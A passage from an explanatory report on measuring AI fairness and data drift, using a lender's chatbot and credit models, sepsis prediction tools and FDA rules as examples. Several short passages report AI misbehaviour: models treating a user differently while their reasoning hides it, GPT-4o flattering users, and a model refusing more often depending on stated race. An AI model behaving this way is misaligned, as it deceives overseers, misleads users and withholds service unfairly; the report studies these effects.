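The gap also varies by subject, from about half a point for missed payments, appeals and foreign income to close to zero for the rest. Since the lender noticed this only after seeing the results, it should write new requests on those three subjects and test them before drawing a conclusion. It could also add a second fluent wording of each request. Any rewording can change an answer, and comparing the answers to two fluent versions shows how large such changes usually are.

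### Checking the grader

Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the grader, which can have its own bias. A grader that scores formal prose higher may mark down a correct answer because the chatbot adopted the customer's casual tone. If the grader's input includes the customer's message, its score for the answer may partly reflect the message.

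The lender can check for this by having people score a sample of the same answers, again without knowing the version. Suppose people give the answers to the fluent versions an average of 4.0 and the others 3.9, while the grading model gives them 4.1 and 3.6. The gap is 0.5 points in the model's scores but only 0.1 in the human scores, so most of it comes from the grading model. A high overall correlation with human scores wouldn't rule this out, because the grading model could rank the answers sensibly within each version and still take 0.4 points off every answer in one of them. The lender therefore needs to compare the model's scores with human scores separately for each version. Errors unrelated to the version matter less, since they tend to cancel out in a large test.

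There is some evidence that models used for scoring have such biases. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language, and often scored them lower than other texts.

Replacing the language model with a simpler automatic measure doesn't fully solve the problem. Some tests use a small model that rates an answer's sentiment as positive or negative. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, point out that such a model adds its own biases and can miss patronising praise because its wording is positive. Human graders may also misread a dialect they don't speak, so at least some should be familiar with it.

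### Requests in less fluent English

People who write English as a second language are an obvious group to test, since many use chatbots to improve their writing. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started from real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese for writing tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a text. A language model translated each request into English up to 14 times, imitating writers of different ability. The researchers set the levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) separately, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). One request at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", which is faulty but easy to understand.

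This produced 190,911 versions. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 and sent it to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another language model scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5.

More fluent requests got better answers. For each one-point rise in one aspect of the request, the quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points, after the researchers adjusted for the length of the request and answer and for the model's size and family. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The analysis covered four aspects and left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. If the four effects add up, as the analysis assumes, going from the lowest level to the highest on all four aspects would raise the score by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points.

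The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a smaller analysis of three models, requests with weak organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weakness. This is a disadvantage for someone who wants help with a job application.

Part of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor English. Requests at a low level for content have vague, undeveloped ideas, and a model can't respond to details they leave out. The grader saw a full reference translation of the original request instead of the version the model received, so it could mark an answer down for not addressing details missing from the model's version. However, human reviewers rated 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the less fluent ones scored about as well as the others. The objection also applies less to the result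 for mechanics, because a misspelt request usually still contains the same facts.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of different requests with similar meanings, again using three models. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics in the requests were associated with better answers, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with worse answers. The overall disadvantage is therefore better established than how much each aspect of the writing contributes to it.

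The grader's scores agreed moderately with people's, with a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the average scores of two people on 100 answers. The researchers did not report whether the grader was harsher than people on answers to less fluent requests. The grader was also one of the 34 models, so it scored its own answers. This is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing levels of fluency.

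A machine wrote the requests, and they imitate only Chinese speakers. The study also covers only a chatbot's first answer, which a real user could improve by explaining further. Zhou and colleagues reply that the extra time and effort is itself an unequal burden.

### Stated identity and dialect

Haq and Saldías compared the effect of what users say about themselves with the effect of how they write. They took the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, for a one-sentence response to each. In three conditions, the user said that he was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In three others, the user said nothing about himself and gave the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the everyday English of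 Singapore.

The analysis used two automatic measures to score more than 24,000 responses. The first is how similar a response is in meaning to Wikipedia's sentence, where 1 is a perfect match. The second, negative regard, uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a text presents people negatively. The score is the estimate for the response minus the estimate for Wikipedia's sentence.

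| User | Compared with | Similarity to Wikipedia | Negative regard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says he is Black | Says he is White | −0.0084 | −0.005 |
| Says he is Singaporean | Says he is White | −0.0097 | −0.008 |
| Writes in AAVE | Standard English | −0.0033 | +0.006 |
| Writes in Singlish | Standard English | +0.0066 | +0.016 |

Users who stated a minority identity got less negative answers, and users who wrote in a dialect got more negative ones. Only Gemma refused any requests, and it did so more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. It refused much less often when the user gave no identity.

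Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models respond cautiously to words such as "Black", but that a dialect does not trigger the same caution. This fits earlier work they cite by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a text mentioned race but judged speakers of the dialect negatively.

The data do not fully support the explanation, because the requests in dialect also lacked the sentence about the user that appeared in the requests with a stated identity. Requests in standard English without that sentence had few refusals too, so its absence may explain most of the drop. The comparisons in the table isolate the effects of identity and dialect better, because the three identity statements differ by a single word and the dialect requests are compared with standard English requests that also lack the sentence about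 the user.

The effects are also small. The largest, 0.016, is a change of 1.6 percentage points in a classifier's estimate. A study of thousands of responses can detect differences that no user would notice, and the researchers set no tolerance band to show which differences matter. A lower score for negative regard is not always better. One sentence was about a former US congressman with a criminal conviction. Some answers to users who stated a minority identity mentioned only "legal trouble", while answers to the dialect versions said he had gone to prison, which was more negative but also more informative.

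The researchers, rather than native speakers, wrote the AAVE and Singlish instructions, with help from a language model, and checked them against linguistic descriptions. The results therefore show how two models respond to a few typical markers of each dialect, and real speakers may write quite differently.

### Regional languages and dialects

When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare versions without a grader. The Slovene DIALECT-COPA test has the same common-sense questions in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia. Stanford HAI reports large drops for several well-known models:

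| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. In the dialect, Mistral and Llama scored only slightly higher. These differences are far larger than those in the study of AAVE and Singlish, but the tasks are not comparable. Here the whole question was in dialect and answering it required understanding the dialect, whereas Haq and Saldías changed only a short instruction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

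Stanford HAI also cites HELM Arabic, a set of seven Arabic benchmarks, as evidence that AI works best in English. LLM-X, a model by the regional company Arabic.ai, came first with 0.86 out of 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.82 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.81. This ranking is weak evidence for the claim because it compares models within Arabic and doesn't show how any of them would score on the same tasks in English. Arabic.ai also helped develop HELM Arabic. In the Indic LLM Arena, where users compare answers in more than 20 Indian languages, models from large US companies took the top places, so good performance in a regional language doesn't always require a regional model. A paired test, such as the Slovenian one, shows more clearly who gets worse answers.

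### What developers report

OpenAI's 2024 paper *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports an early large-scale test of how ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name, since names often suggest gender and ethnicity. The test covered six models and 66 kinds of task, using millions of real chats. A language model compared the answers and looked for harmful stereotypes. Its ratings agreed closely with people's on gender but less well on some kinds of racial bias, which shows why a grader needs a separate check for each group.

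The researchers found that the later stages of training had greatly reduced these biases. The largest remaining effects were in open-ended tasks such as fiction. A summary of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports that the main character's gender in these stories tended to match the one suggested by the user's name. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the study mainly covered English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and that names are only one of the signals a user gives.

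OpenAI still includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 had one, and the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 gave it less than a page. To apply their own tolerance band, outsiders would need to know the requests, the groups, the grader and the interval for each difference, which are hard to fit in a page. The BBQ benchmark can't replace this evaluation because it tests whether a model's answers rely on assumptions about people described in a question, not whether they differ depending on who is asking. BBQ results are also linked to reasoning ability.

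Users also differ in their politics. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI used about 500 prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged. OpenAI checked the answers for five faults, including dismissing a user's viewpoint and amplifying it. It graded them with its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, so human scores would be especially useful for this test.

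Most tests use invented users, which may hide some effects. *User awareness in frontier models*, a forum post from 2026, describes an experiment on 24 models in which one user, Amanda, received less confident answers and lower grades from all six model families. Reading the models' reasoning might not have revealed this. The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed significantly, but the user's identity or the possibility of a test appeared in their reasoning in under 2% of cases.

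### When users should get different answers

A paired-prompt test can measure a difference but can't determine whether it is unfair. Truong and colleagues propose a definition that separates the two questions. It has three parts:

- b, the benefit or harm that a person gets from an answer;
- s, *morally arbitrary* factors, which should make no difference, such as race;
- d, *morally decisive* factors, which can justify a difference, such as need.

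A system is fair if, for every d and any two values s and s′,

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of benefit or harm. People with the same decisive factors should have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary ones. This is stricter than equal averages. If fluent customers always get answers worth 4 points, while others get 5 half the time and 3 the other half, the averages are equal but the distributions are not.

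In the lender's case, b could be the usefulness of an answer, s the customer's fluency and d the customer's financial situation. The formula would then allow advice to differ between a customer with three missed payments and a customer with one, but not between two customers who have the same debts but spell differently.

People can accept this definition and still disagree about whether a factor such as fluency belongs under s or d. Truong and colleagues suggest that a model designed for writing "might reasonably prioritize users who demonstrate clear communication skills". Zhou and colleagues count worse answers to less fluent writers as an inequality, partly because these people use the model to make up for their limited English. Truong and colleagues add that language ability should not keep anyone from essential functions, so the disagreement is largely about which functions are essential.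 Learning how to avoid default seems essential, but getting a polished short story probably isn't.

Truong and colleagues note that giving subscribers better service can systematically exclude poorer people, even though a subscription may seem a fair reason for the difference. They recommend that developers either reduce the correlation between subscribing and income or justify a limit beyond which a subscription no longer excuses a difference in service.

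Developers also treat some users differently on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders, and more cautious refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk. Many people would accept age as a decisive factor, but the limits also apply to people whom the system only predicts to be under 18, so some adults may face them by mistake. Because the prediction is a yes-or-no decision, OpenAI could compare its false positive rate across groups of adults, as the lender does with refusals. If the prediction relied on writing style, for example, it might wrongly restrict adults who are still learning English more often than other adults.

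The hardest disagreement is over what counts as a benefit. Haq and Saldías ask whether dialect speakers are worse off because their answers are harsher, or better off because they get facts that the model softens for others. Some people will see the softer answers as protection and others as censorship, and they raise the possibility of letting users choose. User choice would work for tone, but it is a poor reason to withhold a relevant fact from one group and not another.

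For its own chatbot, the lender can avoid much of this dispute by measuring a narrow benefit, such as whether an answer about a missed payment mentions every form of help available to the customer. Staff can check this against a list without a grading model. The lender could then claim that the rates at which fluent and less fluent customers get complete answers differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

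## Testing for changes in the data

The lender's claim about women and men holds only while "the mix of applicants resembles that of 2024". A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Drift* is a distribution shift that develops over time after release. A recession and an advertising campaign aimed at students would both change the lender's data, but a test that detects one change could easily miss the other.

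### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the details in a loan application, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant defaults. P describes the old data and Q the new data.

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change, but people with the same details default as often as before: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X).
- In a *label shift*, or prior probability shift, defaults become more or less common, but defaulters have the same mix of details as before, and so do people who repay: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y).
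- In a *concept shift*, the relation between details and outcomes changes, so that neither Q(Y | X) nor Q(X | Y) matches the old data.

The first two terms, which Pfohl and colleagues used for differences between groups of people, here describe differences between old and new data. The invented figures below for 1,000 applicants show what each shift could look like to a lender that records only whether people have higher or lower earnings.

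| | Higher earners | Default rate | Lower earners | Default rate | Overall default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old data | 800 | 10% | 200 | 50% | 18% |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 10% | 600 | 50% | 34% |
| Label shift | 722 | 22% | 278 | 72% | 36% |
| Concept shift | 800 | 20% | 200 | 50% | 26% |

The covariate shift nearly doubles the overall default rate, although the risk at each income level is unchanged. The lender can see only incomes when people apply, so it could notice the covariate shift and the label shift straight away. It could not detect the concept shift from incomes alone, because that shift leaves them unchanged. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point more generally, noting that data without the outcomes can have the same distribution before and after such a change.

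Real changes often combine these types. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a model that scores people by income may slowly fail as everyone earns more. But if prices rise too, the same income pays for less, and the relation between income and default has probably changed as well. The paper's example of concept shift is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

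The terminology also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey of the field, uses "concept drift" for any change in the inputs and outcomes taken together, so software advertised as "concept drift detection" may detect only changes in the inputs.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

A label shift can make a system much less useful even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose the lender has a second model that detects fraudulent applications. It has 80% *sensitivity*, another name for the true positive rate, and 90% *specificity*, the share of honest applications it does not flag. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent.

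| Per 1,000 applications | 10% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of fraudulent applications, the formula is

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Investigators who used to find fraud in almost half of the flagged files would now find it in one in seven, and they might reasonably start to ignore the flags. Rebuilding the model on newer data of the same kind might not help much, because the model still distinguishes fraudulent files from honest ones as well as before.

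If the model produces probabilities, the lender can correct them for a label shift by multiplying each case's predicted odds of fraud by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. When the fraud rate falls from 10% to 2%, the multiplier is (2/98)/(10/90), or about 0.18, and a score of 50% becomes about 16%.

The lender can even estimate the new frequency before anyone has investigated a case. If f is the share of applications that the model flags, then

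π = (f − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

When f falls from 17% to 11.4%, the estimate of π falls from 10% to 2%. Researchers call estimating such proportions quantification. The calculation is valid only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If fraudsters have learned to avoid detection, the model also flags fewer applications, and the lender would wrongly conclude that fraud had become rare. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type of shift for quantification methods, and its authors knew of none designed for it.

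### Tests before release

Developers often divide past cases at random into one set for building a model and another for testing it. Both sets then cover the same period, so the test can't show how the model's accuracy changes over time. The lender could instead build a model on loans from 2021 and test it separately on loans from 2022, 2023 and 2024. If the error rates are 14%, 15% and 18%, the lender has a rough idea of how soon it will need a new model.

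The test should reproduce the delays of real use. Because the lender waits a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, any model it releases is based on loans at least a year old. Testing the model on the month after the data used to build it ends would therefore be too easy. Testing on later periods also cannot show what happens in a recession unless one of those periods included a recession.

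The lender can check whether a model works in new places by building it on all regions but one, testing it on the region left out, and repeating this for every region. The worst result is usually more informative than the average, because the next region could resemble the worst one.

Testers can also alter the data deliberately. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a model trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. For the lender, realistic alterations include an empty employer field, incomes entered by the month instead of the year, and a credit agency that rounds its scores differently. These changes don't affect whether somebody repays, so the recorded outcomes remain valid. But if the lender raises all incomes by 10% to imitate wage growth and keeps the old outcomes, it assumes that the extra money would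 have made no difference to repayment.

### Reweighting old data

If the lender knows how the inputs will change, it can estimate the model's future error rate from old loans. It gives each old case the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is the frequency of cases like x in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. The estimated error rate is then

Σ w(xᵢ)eᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

where eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about case i and 0 if it was right.

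In the covariate shift above, higher earners fall from 80% of applicants to 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Lower earners rise from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. If the model is wrong about 8% of higher earners and 20% of lower earners, its error rate is 10.4% on the old data and 15.2% after reweighting.

The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 new loans. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 500. With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count how often each occurs, so statisticians train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones and derive the weights from its predictions. If that model does no better than guessing, its predictions provide no evidence that the inputs differ.

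Reweighting fails if the old data contain no similar cases. Suppose students will make up 20% of new applicants and the old data include none. P(x) is zero for students, so their weight is undefined, but the calculation uses only old cases and therefore runs without an error message. It gives every other applicant a weight of 0.8. If the model was wrong about 10% of them, the estimate for the new population is still 10%. The true error rate could be anything from 8%, if the model is right about every student, to 28%, if it is wrong about all of them. The lender can catch this particular failure by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is 0.8.

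Having a few similar cases isn't much better. If two of the 1,000 old applicants were students, each would get a weight of 100, the effective sample size would fall to 48, and those two people would largely determine the result. The method also assumes that the relation between applicants' details and default has stayed the same, which can't be confirmed from the inputs.

### The Epic sepsis model

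Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Hospitals have tested the model in many places, and the results show how hard it can be to identify the reason for a disappointing score.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight stays with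 an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

The model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, gives the developer's own range as 77% to 83%.

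Michigan's patients may not explain the whole difference, because the label had changed too. The researchers defined sepsis by official diagnostic criteria, while Epic had used a definition based on treatment. Epic also objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a fair objection to using the study to measure the model's potential, but it doesn't help patients at a hospital that turned the model on without tuning it.

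Later tests of the first version also found poor performance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another study, in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before doctors ordered tests or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a model is vulnerable to concept shift, because the meaning of an antibiotic order depends on local habits that can change.

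In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each adapted it. At each site, they chose the cutoff score that identified 60% of sepsis cases.

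| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. Some of the improvement may come from local training, since the researchers could not test the new version without it.

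MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 50%. The hospitals also needed such different alert thresholds that one copying another's could miss many more cases than it expected.

These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. They made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

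In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of the model on visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. For the same patients with the same scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A change of definition could account for a good part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021, although this study tested a different version of the model.

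The mix of patients also affected the AUROC. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Sepsis was rare among them, and the model could easily give most of them a low score. A hospital with fewer such visits would get a lower AUROC from the same model, even if the model worked equally well there for each type of patient.

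Dutta and colleagues calculated performance every week and found no drift. This is reassuring for a model about a year old, but less than six months of data can't show how it would perform after several years. Their test was *silent*, meaning doctors never saw the scores. At the four health systems, by contrast, the model was already sending alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert can increase the chance that it is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues argue that the effect was probably limited because sepsis rates didn't change and the new alerts replaced alerts from the old version.

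### Monitoring after release

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance may decline while measures such as processor and memory use look normal. The lender therefore has to monitor the data itself.

A test for changes in the data begins with a *reference sample*, which should come from the data that supported the claim, such as 10,000 applications from 2024. Comparing each month only with the month before could miss a slow drift, because the change from one month to the next might always be too small to notice.

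The lender then measures the distance between the reference sample and recent applications. Credit companies often use the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides an input into bands and compares the share of cases in each band:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the reference sample in band i and qᵢ is the share of recent cases.

| Income band | Reference | March | September |
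| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 25% | 19% |
| Highest | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| PSI | | 0.06 | 0.30 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The rule does not adjust for sample size. With ten bands, a branch that receives 100 applications a month would have an average PSI of about 0.09 even if its applicants had not changed. The index also does not detect changes within a band, and it becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one of the samples.

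The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* doesn't need bands. For every income x, it takes the share of people who earn x or less in each sample, and it uses the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

For September, D is at least 0.22, because 72% of recent applicants are in the two lowest bands, compared with 50% of the reference sample. With n cases in one sample and m in the other, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if D is above about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). That limit is 0.19 for two samples of 100 but only 0.02 for two samples of 10,000. With samples of 10,000, moving just over 2% of applicants from the lowest band to the next would trigger an alarm, although the PSI would be about 0.003.

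The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows whether chance could explain a change, and the PSI roughly measures its size. Both examine one input at a time, so they would miss a month in which incomes and debts each looked normal but the people with the lowest incomes now had the largest debts. Training a model to tell old applications from new ones can reveal such a change.

The lender can then set the *alarm limit* a little above the highest monthly distance from a past period when error rates were stable, instead of relying on a rule of thumb. If it runs a significance test on each input, it should also correct for the number of tests, as it does when it compares many groups.

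An alarm shows only that the inputs differ from the reference sample, so the lender needs a fresh labelled sample to find out whether errors have increased. For the fraud model, investigators could check 500 recent applications drawn at random, including ones the model did not flag. If 2% are fraudulent, the sample contains about 490 honest applications, enough to measure the false positive rate to within about 3 points, but only about ten fraudulent ones. If the model caught eight of those ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 48% to 94%, so the lender would need a much larger sample to notice a decline.

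The lender's response depends on what it finds in the sample. If errors are still within the limit, it can record the change and carry on. Otherwise, it can correct the scores after a label shift, but after a concept shift it will probably have to rebuild the model with recent outcomes. Until the model is rebuilt, the lender can stop using it for the affected applicants and have loan officers decide. The lender should write these options down in advance and name the person who can switch the model off. A rebuilt model needs to pass the release tests again, including the comparison of women and men.

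### False alarms, missed changes and late outcomes

Drift in the inputs can be harmless or even helpful. Suppose a simple model flags every lower earner in the first example. On the old data, it misses 80 defaults and wrongly flags 100 people who would repay, an error rate of 18%. If higher earners rise from 80% to 95% of applicants and the risk of default in each income group stays the same, the PSI is 0.23, close to the usual limit for a large change. Yet the error rate falls to 12%, because the model is right more often about higher earners than about lower earners.

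The concept shift in the same example has a PSI of zero, yet missed defaults double from 80 to 160 and the error rate rises to 26%. No distance measure could detect this shift from recorded incomes, however sensitive the alarm. Monitoring the inputs is still useful because it is quick and inexpensive, but a month without an alarm is not evidence that the model still works.

Loan outcomes can answer the question, but only after a delay. Because the lender's definition of default covers a full year, loans from January 2026 don't all have a final label until January 2027. Using the labels available before then would be badly misleading, since after six months the only loans with a final label are the defaults.

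The lender can get an earlier sign by comparing loans at the same age. If 4% of the borrowers from January are 30 days behind three months into their loans, compared with 2% of earlier borrowers at the same point, something has probably changed. Staff would first need to use older loans to check that being 30 days behind at three months predicts default.

The missing outcomes of refused applicants become a more serious problem after release. Once the lender refuses everyone the model flags, it can't observe the wrongful refusals it claimed it would limit. Lending to a small random sample of flagged applicants would again provide direct evidence. Having experienced staff reassess some refusals is cheaper, but it only substitutes their predictions for the model's.

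There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of methods for putting responsible AI into production systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. Still, a company that buys a drift detector should ask how often the detector has raised false alarms and missed failures on data like the company's own.

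### Language models

The lender can compare new loan applications with the ones it used to build its screening model, but it can't do the same for its chatbot because the company that supplies the language model usually doesn't publish the training data. Without that data, nobody outside the company can tell which customer questions are unlike anything the model has seen, or supply the P(x) that the reweighting formula needs. The lender could instead sort the first month's questions by subject and language, use them as a reference sample, and track changes with the PSI. This would show whether customers' questions differ from those the lender used to test the chatbot, but not whether the model can answer them.

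Unknown training data also makes published tests less reliable. If a model saw the questions and answers during training, a problem known as *contamination*, its score may partly reflect memory. The lender could write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. Suppose a model answers 92% of 400 published questions correctly but only 84% of 400 new ones. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 12.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could be due to contamination, but the new questions may also be harder. Having people answer both sets would help to separate these explanations.

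The supplier can also change the model while the product's name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither could really tell primes from other numbers. In the terms used for the fraud model, the test measured sensitivity but not specificity. The fall in accuracy showed a change in the model's usual answer rather than a collapse in its ability, though that change could still have broken software that relied on the old answers.

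An update can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for this behaviour.

The lender can protect itself by choosing a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and asking for notice before any change. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and even while the version stays the same, other things may change, such as the safety filters or the numerical precision that affected verdicts in Zhang and Chu's experiments. So the lender should also send the chatbot the same 200 private questions every week. Because the questions never change, a drop in the score can't come from different customers.

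Suppose the chatbot answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly before an update and 168 afterwards. The number of answers that changed in each direction matters more than the total. If 18 became wrong and 6 became right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If 30 became wrong and 18 became right, the net change is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the drop could well be ordinary variation between runs.

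### Monitoring and updating medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has done more to address planned updates than drift. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell an AI device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For instance, the manufacturer could retrain a hospital device on newer scans, provided the device passes the tests specified in the plan.

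Few manufacturers use this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. They found all four elements they looked for, including a way to notify users, in 72% of those plans. Manufacturers without a plan can still apply for permission to make a particular change, so the other devices may also change.

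The FDA's general advice on monitoring AI devices is still a draft from January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's recommendation that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing this guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged the problem with testing only before release, writing that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It also asked hospitals and manufacturers how they detect drift and what triggers a closer look, which suggests that there is no accepted method yet.

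Devices based on generative AI are also difficult because a manufacturer may not control the underlying model. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper's ideas include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output.

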